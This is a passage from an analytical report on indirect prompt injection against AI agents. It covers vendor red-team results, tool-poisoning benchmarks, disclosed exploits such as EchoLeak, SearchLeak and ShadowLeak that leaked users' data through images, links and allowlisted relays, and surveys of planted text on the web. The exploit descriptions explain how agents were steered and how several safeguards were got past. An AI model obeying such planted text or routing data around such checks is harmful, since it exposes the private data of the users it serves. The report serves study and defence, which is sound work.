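These rates are low, but the attacks were fixed ones that had worked on other models, and Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its card also includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer Claude models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason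 before acting.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% repeats what CAISI found with a model two years older. Training had made the newer models more resistant, but only to attacks that testers knew about. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers can seldom practise on the exact scenario they will face.

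The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. They reduced the attack success rate by four-fifths for Opus 5 but by only about a fifth for Sonnet 5. Like the model's own training, the probes depend on recognising an attack.

Fable 5.1's score of 9.26% against the first attacker almost entirely reflects the performance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software passes it to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in that test. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on these succeeded. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled hacking, and those may have been the more dangerous ones.

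In another test, Shade attacked Fable 5.1 in 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. Anthropic also tested agents in a web browser, using attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which combines the injection probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

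### How OpenAI looks for attacks on its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, and the attacker had more inside knowledge than any outsider would have.

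Before choosing an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, often several times. An outside attacker would have much less to learn from, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. This was an unintended request, although it went to someone the user knew. OpenAI says the attacking model found strategies that its human testers had missed, and that the company retrained the agent to resist them. It published no success rates, so the post is good evidence that such attacks existed but not that the retraining removed most of them.

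OpenAI has since released figures for a similar automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks typed directly by the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for attacks hidden in content the agent read. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, with scores of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 still worked.

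Developers differ in how much they publish about injection attacks. VentureBeat compared them in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A developer that reports that strong attacks often succeed may therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing.

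### An outside comparison of the newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests several of the newest models. It uses tasks from a benchmark of professional work, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, with inserted attacks generated from patterns PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor reports results for five attempts.

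| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the top few is much less certain because their margins of error overlap. All the published percentages are consistent with a total of 210 test cases, which would mean Gemini 4 Carbon's score represents only five successes.

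PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that attacks work, but its results are a useful check on developers' published results. Opus 5 did worse on PromptArmor's test with five attempts than on Gray Swan's benchmark with 15, and the Claude models no longer came first. The two tests use different attacks and tasks, so neither is necessarily wrong. To find out which difference matters, testers would have to change one thing at a time. Salbego (2026) sets out this approach in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, based on a study of 14 models.

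The tests also differ in what they let the attacker do and in whether the attacker wanted the agent to contact an outside address.

| Test | Did the attack adapt? | Attempts | Did any planted task contact an outside address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's early test | Yes, people wrote new attacks for the model | 1, and 25 in a follow-up | Yes, including a download from an untrusted URL |
| Gray Swan competition | Yes, people revised attacks after seeing replies | Repeated, 271,588 in total | Data theft was among the goals |
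| Gray Swan benchmark | No | Up to 15 | Data theft was among the goals |
| Shade, coding and computer use | Yes, with training on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | Not specified |
| Anthropic's browser test | No, testers wrote the attacks for an older model | 10 per scenario | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Atlas attacker | Yes, with access to the agent's reasoning | Repeated | Yes, by email |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks generated from known patterns | 5 | Data theft was among the goals |

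None of these tests reports a separate success rate for network requests to unintended URLs. The experiments in the previous section measure this more directly, but mostly on older or smaller models.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

A low rate can still be a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is one minus the probability that all of them fail:

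$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 1 - 0.366 = 0.634$$

The attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent, but they usually aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If those attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

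The difference arises because some attacks and scenarios are much easier than others. If one planted text in every 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating a text that doesn't work achieves nothing. Picking a new text at random each time gives the attacker a 63% chance over 100 attempts.

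Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, and the average over $m$ scenarios is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right] \le 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^n$$

The two sides are equal for a single attempt, or when every scenario is equally hard. Otherwise the left side is smaller, because many successes come in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded.

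Anthropic's results show this clustering. The first version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios should have beaten nearly all of them, but Shade beat only 27. In the computer-use test, all five successes against Opus 5 came in the same scenario. CAISI found similar clustering across its five planted tasks, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%.

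However, extra attempts can help the attacker a great deal. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards on, it still reached 57.1%. An attacker can also learn from failures and improve later attempts. But repeated attempts give a defender more chances to notice and block the attacker.

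Clustering also makes a perfect score less informative. Anthropic's auto mode stopped all 1,100 browser attacks on Fable 5.1, which consisted of ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. If every attempt is independent, the Wilson interval used earlier for the ChatGPT trials gives an upper limit of about 0.35% on the attack success rate. If attempts within a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 110 independent results, and the upper limit is about 3.4%. The true limit for attacks of this kind probably lies between the two, and neither figure covers attacks designed to defeat auto mode.

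Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it. If a text works on one agent, it will often work on others with the same model and set-up. This clustering of successes makes it less likely that anyone falls victim than if the attempts were independent, but more likely that many people do at once.

### When the planted text is in a tool's description

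In the tests described so far, the planted text was in content that the agent read during its task. Planted text can also be in a tool's description, which the software adds to the prompt before the work begins so that the agent knows what the tool does. With MCP, whoever runs a server writes the descriptions of its tools. Security researchers call the abuse of these descriptions tool poisoning.

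In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious MCP server could make an agent leak a user's WhatsApp messages. The agent was connected to both WhatsApp and the malicious server, whose tool looked harmless when the user approved it. The server later changed the tool's description to one that steered the agent into sending the user's message history to the attacker through the genuine WhatsApp tool. A host allowlist that permitted WhatsApp would not have stopped this. The demonstration did not measure how often the attack would work.

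MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents follow poisoned tool descriptions. It uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and the added descriptions tell the agent to misuse the server's genuine tools. The attacks are fixed in advance. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to those models being better at following instructions. Even the model that refused most often did so less than 3% of the time, so open refusals explain few of the failed attacks.

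A false description can also bias which tool an agent picks. An agent with many tools typically searches their descriptions for a shortlist, and the model then chooses from it. ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), adds one tool whose description is optimised to be shortlisted and then chosen. The researchers developed the description on a substitute model and then tested it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without access to its internals. The agent chose the attacker's tool 96.7% of the time on one standard set of tasks. Calling such a tool sends the details of the task to software that the attacker controls, so choosing the tool can itself cause an unintended request.

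### The wrong tool, or the right tool with altered arguments

An operator can often prevent an agent from calling the wrong tool. An agent that summarises web pages does not need to run programs, so the operator can withhold the shell. Planted text may still lead the model to attempt a command, but the software has no shell to run it in. An operator can also keep unknown tools out of the agent's tool collection, which would prevent an attack like ToolHijacker.

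An agent that calls the right tool with altered arguments is harder to stop. Arguments are the values the model fills in, such as the recipient of an email or the URL of a page. The operator can't withhold the tool, because the user's task requires it, so a safeguard has to judge whether each value is the one the user wanted.

Often the user never stated the value. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. The call has the same form either way, and the safeguard has no trusted number to check the account number against. A list of approved payees would help, but it would also block the first payment to any new supplier.

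The competition scenarios have the same difficulty, because Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions related to the agent's current task. An agent that sorts email may legitimately mark some messages as read, so the action is harmful only when it marks the wrong message. CAISI's test in which the agent emailed an untrusted recipient is similar.

The address is the critical argument in a network request. An agent that does web research must be able to fetch pages, often from sites the user has never heard of. A rule about which tools it may use can't separate useful requests from harmful ones, so any restriction has to be based on where a request is going and what it contains.

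## Weaknesses disclosed in deployed products

Some researchers attack products already in use to see whether those products will send unintended requests. The researchers usually control the server that receives the request, so they can see whether it arrived and what it contained. They normally report a weakness privately to the vendor and allow time for a fix before publishing what they did.

Many published weaknesses have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

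### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches that employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of this information by sending the employee an email. Aim named the weakness EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

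*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the vulnerability. An email to an employee contained planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, that text entered the prompt. Copilot then wrote a reply containing an image whose address included private information. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to an outside server. The reply didn't cite the email. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say the employee would have noticed at most an apparently broken image or link.

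Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to use Copilot. Ravia reports that the test email came up in response to questions on various topics but doesn't say how often, so it's unclear how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved for it. The context would not contain everything the employee could open, but it could easily include confidential material, since employees use Copilot to ask about their work.

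Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped the attack. A classifier looked for planted instructions in incoming text, a filter removed external links from replies, and an allowlist limited the hosts from which the chat window could load images. Aim's researchers got past all three. The allowlist failed because a Microsoft service on it relayed the request to the outside server. As far as Aim knew, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the leak.

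Aim reported the weakness in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft first tried to fix it in April and discovered related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about this kind of weakness. Microsoft said the problem had not affected any customers.

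EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, as was the attack two years earlier in which Greshake and colleagues steered Bing Chat with planted text. Reddy and Gujral still describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and say that such attacks had previously been largely theoretical. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that EchoLeak was the first known attack on a major AI application to cause such a leak without any specific action by the user. Reddy and Gujral take the details of the attack from Aim's report, so their paper doesn't independently confirm them.

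### SearchLeak: the same product a year later

In June 2026, the data-security company Varonis disclosed another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its search page for businesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot had the same access as the user and could search their email, calendar, stored files and other indexed company documents.

SearchLeak required the user to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it. It contained the attacker's text, which the search page passed to Copilot as if the user had typed it. Unlike an attack hidden in an email, this would have fooled even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from outside data, because the software labelled the attacker's text as the user's.

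Copilot then searched the mailbox and wrote a reply containing an image whose address included the title of an email. Microsoft had a safeguard to make such images harmless, but it acted only after the browser had requested the image. As with EchoLeak, a permitted Microsoft service relayed the request to the outside server. A company monitoring its own network would therefore have seen only a connection to Microsoft.

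In Varonis's example, the email title that reached the outside server contained the kind of security code websites send to confirm a login. Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. That is plausible given what Copilot could search, but the published example shows only the title reaching the server.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis published its report. The advisory identifies the weakness as CVE-2026-42824 and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, that customers did not need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. Neither document gives the date Varonis reported the problem to Microsoft, so it is unknown how long the fix took.

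The advisory rates SearchLeak "critical" but gives it a severity score of 6.5, which is only "medium" on the standard scale. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The scoring formula suggests a reason for the difference. Microsoft classed SearchLeak as a weakness that an outsider can easily exploit over a network, without an account, to read confidential data but not to change it. For such a weakness, the score is

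$$3.60 + 4.57\,U$$

rounded up to one decimal place, where $U$ is 0.62 if the attack needs some action by the user and 0.85 if it doesn't. The first value gives 6.5 and the second gives 7.5. The disagreement may therefore be entirely about whether the user's click should count.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The database therefore rated the two weaknesses as equally severe, while Microsoft gave them scores almost three points apart. These scores describe what an attack needs and what it could do, but not how often it works.

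### Messages and link previews

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with its user's access to files, email and Teams. Users can add skills, which are files that tell the agent how to do particular jobs, and often download them from the internet. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which five lines of an 81-line skill file were planted text. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent the user a Teams message containing images. Each image's address included a link that let anyone who had it download one of the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the server in those addresses.

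According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. Opening a message can cause further requests to outside servers, so this exception is risky even though it seems reasonable. Here, Teams made those requests after the agent had sent its message, so a restriction that covered only the agent's own traffic would not have stopped them.

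Cowork normally switches between two Claude models. The attack leaked more files with the more capable one, Claude Opus 4.7, because that model searched for relevant documents more thoroughly. PromptArmor recommends that administrators limit what users can access. Administrators can also block file downloads, but users then can't print the affected files or open them in Word or Excel.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports a separate flaw that let code in the agent's sandbox contact outside servers. Microsoft had mitigated the flaw by 19 August 2026, eight weeks after hearing of it.

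Messaging apps create a similar problem when they preview links. Many people talk to OpenClaw, the agent that LivePI tested, through Telegram or Slack. If planted text makes the agent reply with a link containing private data, the app may request that link to build a preview, which leaks the data without a click from the user. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was exposed when used with Telegram's default settings, and that users could prevent the leak by turning previews off.

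PromptArmor also runs a public website where people can test their own combination of agent and app. The site lists the programs that fetch previews, such as Slack's, so the request may come from the messaging company's servers instead of the user's computer. In that case, a restriction on the computer running the agent would again fail to block the request.

### Agents that browse

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends up to half an hour searching the web and any services the user has connected, then writes a report. In 2025, the security company Radware found that an email could make the agent send out data from the user's inbox. The attack worked only if the user had connected Gmail and asked for research that covered the inbox. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent then read the text planted in the email and opened a web address containing an employee's name and home address.

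Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a company's firewall and the security software on its computers could not have detected or blocked it. Only OpenAI could have enforced an egress restriction. Radware notes that ChatGPT limited the sites from which a chat could load images, but found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

Radware also describes its failed attempts, which few disclosures do. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the early versions of the attack. Later versions worked intermittently, and the agent sometimes contacted the server without including the data. Radware reports that after more revisions the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but it doesn't say how many tests it ran.

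Fellou and Perplexity's Comet are web browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but that protection doesn't help if an agent can visit both sites while logged in as the user and copy data from one to the other.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in *Agentic Browser Security*. The attack leaked the user's email address and a one-time password, enough to take over the user's Perplexity account, according to Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet*. Perplexity made a first fix within two days of Brave's report. Its head of communications later said the flaw was fixed, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

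By October, Brave had found that Comet could also be attacked through screenshots. Users could ask questions about a screenshot, and the agent could follow text in the image that was too faint for a person to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) also describes an attack on Fellou that used plainly visible text. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to a page, because the browser passed the page's contents to the model even if the user hadn't asked for a summary. Willison (2026) notes that it was unclear whether either browser's maker had fixed these problems when Brave published them.

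### Code editors connected to outside content

Cursor is a code editor with an agent, and developers can use MCP to connect it to Jira, a system for tracking bugs and other tasks. Some companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can write text that a developer's agent will read. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that a malicious ticket could make Cursor send out secrets from the developer's code or local files. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) credits the finding to Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs. As with EchoLeak, this "zero-click" attack still requires the user to do something; here, the developer has to ask Cursor about the ticket. Willison says the attack worked at least some of the time.

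Amazon's Kiro is a similar editor. Mindgard, another security company, found that text planted in a software project could make Kiro send out sensitive information from the user's computer. The user had to open the project in a particular way and then send the agent any message, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). The attack worked even if the user had marked the project as untrusted.

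In Kiro's case, the agent changed the editor's settings, and another feature of the editor then made the request that sent the data. A safeguard that checked only the addresses in the agent's own tool calls could have missed this request, but a restriction on all of the computer's outgoing traffic might have blocked it.

| Product | Date | Finder | Route out | What the user did | Data shown to leave | Vendor's response |
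|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | Public by May 2026 | PromptArmor | Images in a message | Added a skill, asked for a review and opened the message | Download links for files | None in the finder's report |
| OpenClaw with Telegram | Not given | PromptArmor | Link preview | Used the agent through Telegram | A name and an API key | None in the finder's report |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | Reported June 2025 | Radware | Page opened by the agent | Connected Gmail and asked for research on the inbox | An employee's name and address | Fixed by early August 2025 |
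| Comet, first flaw | Reported July 2025 | Brave | Agent's browser | Asked about a web page | Email address and one-time password | Fixed, according to Perplexity |
| Comet, screenshots | Reported October 2025 | Brave | Page opened by the agent | Took a screenshot and asked about it | Account email address | None in the finder's report |
| Fellou | Reported August 2025 | Brave | Page opened by the agent | Asked the browser to open a page | Title of a recent email | None in the finder's report |
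| Cursor with Jira | Public August 2025 | Zenity Labs | Web request by the agent | Asked about a ticket | Secrets from code or local files | "Known issue" |
| Amazon Kiro | Public August 2026 | Mindgard | Another feature of the editor | Opened a project and sent a message | Sensitive local data | Fixed in January 2026 |

### Why disclosures don't give a success rate

A disclosure shows that an attack was possible on one version of a product, with the settings the researchers used. That is enough to refute a claim that the product's safeguards always work, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

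Most of these reports don't say how many times the researchers tried. PromptArmor does for Copilot Cowork, where the attack worked in all five trials. With the Wilson interval used earlier, the lower limit on the true success rate is

$$\frac{n}{n + z^2} = \frac{5}{5 + 3.84} \approx 0.57$$

So the result was not a rare fluke, but the true success rate for that planted text could be from about 57% to 100%. Radware's 100% is harder to interpret without the number of tests. Both figures also describe text that the researchers had refined until it worked, so neither measures how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed.

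Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. If 100 researchers each try an attack that has a 1% chance of success, at least one may well succeed and publish, and readers would see that report but none of the failures. The number of disclosures about a product therefore partly reflects how many people have tested it. Microsoft's products may appear so often in this section because researchers have more reason to examine them, rather than because they are less secure than their rivals.

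The results also go out of date. The Kiro attack worked on version 0.7.45, but the current version was 1.0.337 when Mindgard's findings appeared. Someone could still install the old version to test the attack. Nobody outside Microsoft or OpenAI can test EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ShadowLeak this way, because the affected products run on the companies' servers and the vulnerable versions are gone.

The vendors' own advisories add little detail. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the public record for EchoLeak, describes the weakness in one sentence. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak is almost as brief. Still, a vendor has little reason to confirm a weakness that doesn't exist, so the cases that ended in an acknowledged fix are well established. The evidence is weaker for Fellou and the second Comet flaw because only the finder's account supports each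 claim.

### Who finds these weaknesses

Most of those who reported these weaknesses have a commercial interest in the subject. Aim's report ends by promoting its own protection against the type of attack it describes, and Radware's invites readers to try a forthcoming security product. Varonis and PromptArmor advertise their services with their findings. Brave was developing its own browsing agent when it criticised Comet. Such interests give companies a reason to choose dramatic examples and to emphasise the data an attacker might have taken rather than the data actually received. The interests don't make the findings false, and several of the affected vendors confirmed them.

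*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. The researchers were at IBM and weren't advertising a product, so their work provides a partial check on the other disclosures. In one product, an assistant that diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub, text planted in a bug report made the assistant run commands that opened a connection to an outside server. Through that connection, the testers could reach copies of other customers' code.

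The second product let users build their own agents and placed no restrictions on outgoing traffic. Its developers had enforced few security restrictions because they assumed users would add their own safeguards before deploying an agent. The testers were acting as the product's users, so this case doesn't show that planted text could have steered an agent.

The IBM tests support the view that these weaknesses are real and not invented by security marketers, but the paper doesn't name the products, so others can't check the results. The team tests products regularly and chose to write about two in which it found serious problems, so the results are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

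### When a vendor calls it a known issue

Vendors have responded differently to similar reports. According to Willison, the email service Superhuman treated a leak found by PromptArmor as a high-priority incident and fixed it. Google told a researcher who had found a leak in Antigravity that the leak was "intended behavior". Cursor said Zenity's attack was a known issue and advised users to connect only to MCP servers that access trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with Jira, which is useful to an agent because it collects reports from other people.

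In these replies, the vendors don't deny that the requests were sent. The disagreement is about who should prevent them. PromptArmor itself describes the Copilot Cowork leak as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug, and published it so that users would know what they were accepting. If the cause is that an agent reads outside text while it has access to private data, fixing one route for leaking data may leave others open. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and a year later Varonis got data out of Copilot by a similar route. Mindgard's attack on Kiro likewise built on an earlier leak that it had reported in the same editor.

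Statements that nobody exploited a weakness also call for caution. Microsoft said this about EchoLeak and SearchLeak. It runs the servers involved, so it was well placed to check, but it did not explain in either statement what it searched for. Radware told The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) that it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. But according to Radware, such an attack would have left almost no trace outside OpenAI's systems, so an outside company would have been unlikely to see one. OpenAI did not say in its statement to The Record whether it had checked its own records for earlier attacks.

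## What has been observed in live use

Demonstrations on real products show that an attack can work, but not whether anyone is carrying out such attacks. In live use, three claims need separate evidence: that planted text exists, that agents read it, and that agents acted on it. A web search can establish that the text exists. Establishing that an agent acted on it requires a record of what the agent did and why, and few such records are public.

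### How much planted text is on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the 27,860 matches by manual review and by grouping similar cases. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were instructions meant for AI systems, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

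That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The true rates are probably higher, because the search could find only known phrases and would have missed most text in other languages. It also missed pages that require a login and any site that shows its planted text only to AI agents. A web crawl doesn't cover emails, support tickets or chat messages, although several of the product weaknesses described earlier depended on them.

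Site operators had placed 81% of this text on their own sites. Another 18% was in content that others had submitted for publication, such as job advertisements, and only 220 instances (2%) were in comments and similar posts by users.

To study what the texts were for, the researchers added 3,312 more found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. In the combined set, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts, and nearly nine in ten of the texts were invisible to people viewing the pages normally. The table shows their apparent aims. Some texts had more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the 15,387 texts.

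| Apparent aim | Planted texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make an AI system produce junk or malfunction | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 texts were written to steal data, nine of them to obtain a model's standing instructions and four to obtain other secrets. Many of the remaining texts reflect a dispute between site owners and the companies that scrape their content.

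Some of the defensive texts could still cause unintended requests. The bot-detection category includes 598 "honeypots", found on only 18 hosts. These are designed to make an agent reveal itself by doing something a human visitor wouldn't, such as contacting an outside address. The site owner may have a good reason to set such a trap, but the agent's user didn't intend the request.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text at that time. They conclude that such text is highly durable. However, they started from pages that still had it in October 2025, so this figure can't show how quickly other sites removed theirs. When they rechecked the texts in ordinary page elements in January 2026, 34% were gone.

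### Whether models followed the text they found

The same study tested 100 of the planted texts on 13 models. Each model received each page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response, and summarised each version, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read every output to see whether the model had followed the planted text instead of summarising the page.

Models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source ones, and it was highest, at 8%, when small models received plain text. The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. About a quarter of runs with the complete response failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the lower rates for the longer formats are partly misleading. In six runs, a model warned about the planted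 text but still followed it.

These models had no tools, so they could not send a request even if they followed the text. The test also used text the researchers had found, most of which nobody had refined against a particular model. The low rates therefore don't conflict with the much higher rates in competitions, where people revised their attacks until they worked.

By a rough calculation from the prevalence and compliance figures, a million agents each reading 100 random pages a day would come across about 800 pages with planted text and, at the rate in this test, follow the text on about 13. Fewer than one of the 800 pages would contain text aimed at stealing data. Real agents don't read random pages, and a serious attacker would choose a page or inbox that a valuable target is likely to read. But the calculation suggests that an agent browsing the open web in late 2025 was far more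 likely to meet a prank or a site owner's protest than an attempt at theft.

### Is the amount of malicious text growing?

Google ran a similar search, described in *AI threats in the wild* in April 2026. It searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage, and had people review the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%.

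Google did not publish the counts behind the 32% increase, which makes it hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 are both 32%, but the first could easily be due to chance. Even a large count could be misleading, because one operator can put the same text on hundreds of pages. The figure also covers only three months and does not measure how many agents followed the text.

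Most of the texts Google found were crude. A few were written to steal data, and the example Google gave looked like an experiment by the site's author. Google saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Other texts tried to make an agent delete its user's files. One site tried to lure AI systems to a second page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. That attack could succeed if the system just requested the page, even if it sent no data out.

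Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more useful targets and attackers can automate more of their work. This forecast is plausible, but the 32% rise is weak support for it.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint, which sells security software, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns of planted text, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint's researchers still thought that templates shared between sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found much the same reuse but say that their data do not show coordination. Site owners can copy a template from one another or from a blog post, so reuse alone is poor evidence of an organised group.

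Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, reported cases from its own internet monitoring in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Khodayari and colleagues note that these included disguised text and text that a page generates as it loads, both of which a search for known phrases can miss. Like Google's report, *Fooling AI Agents* does not estimate how common planted text is across the web.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

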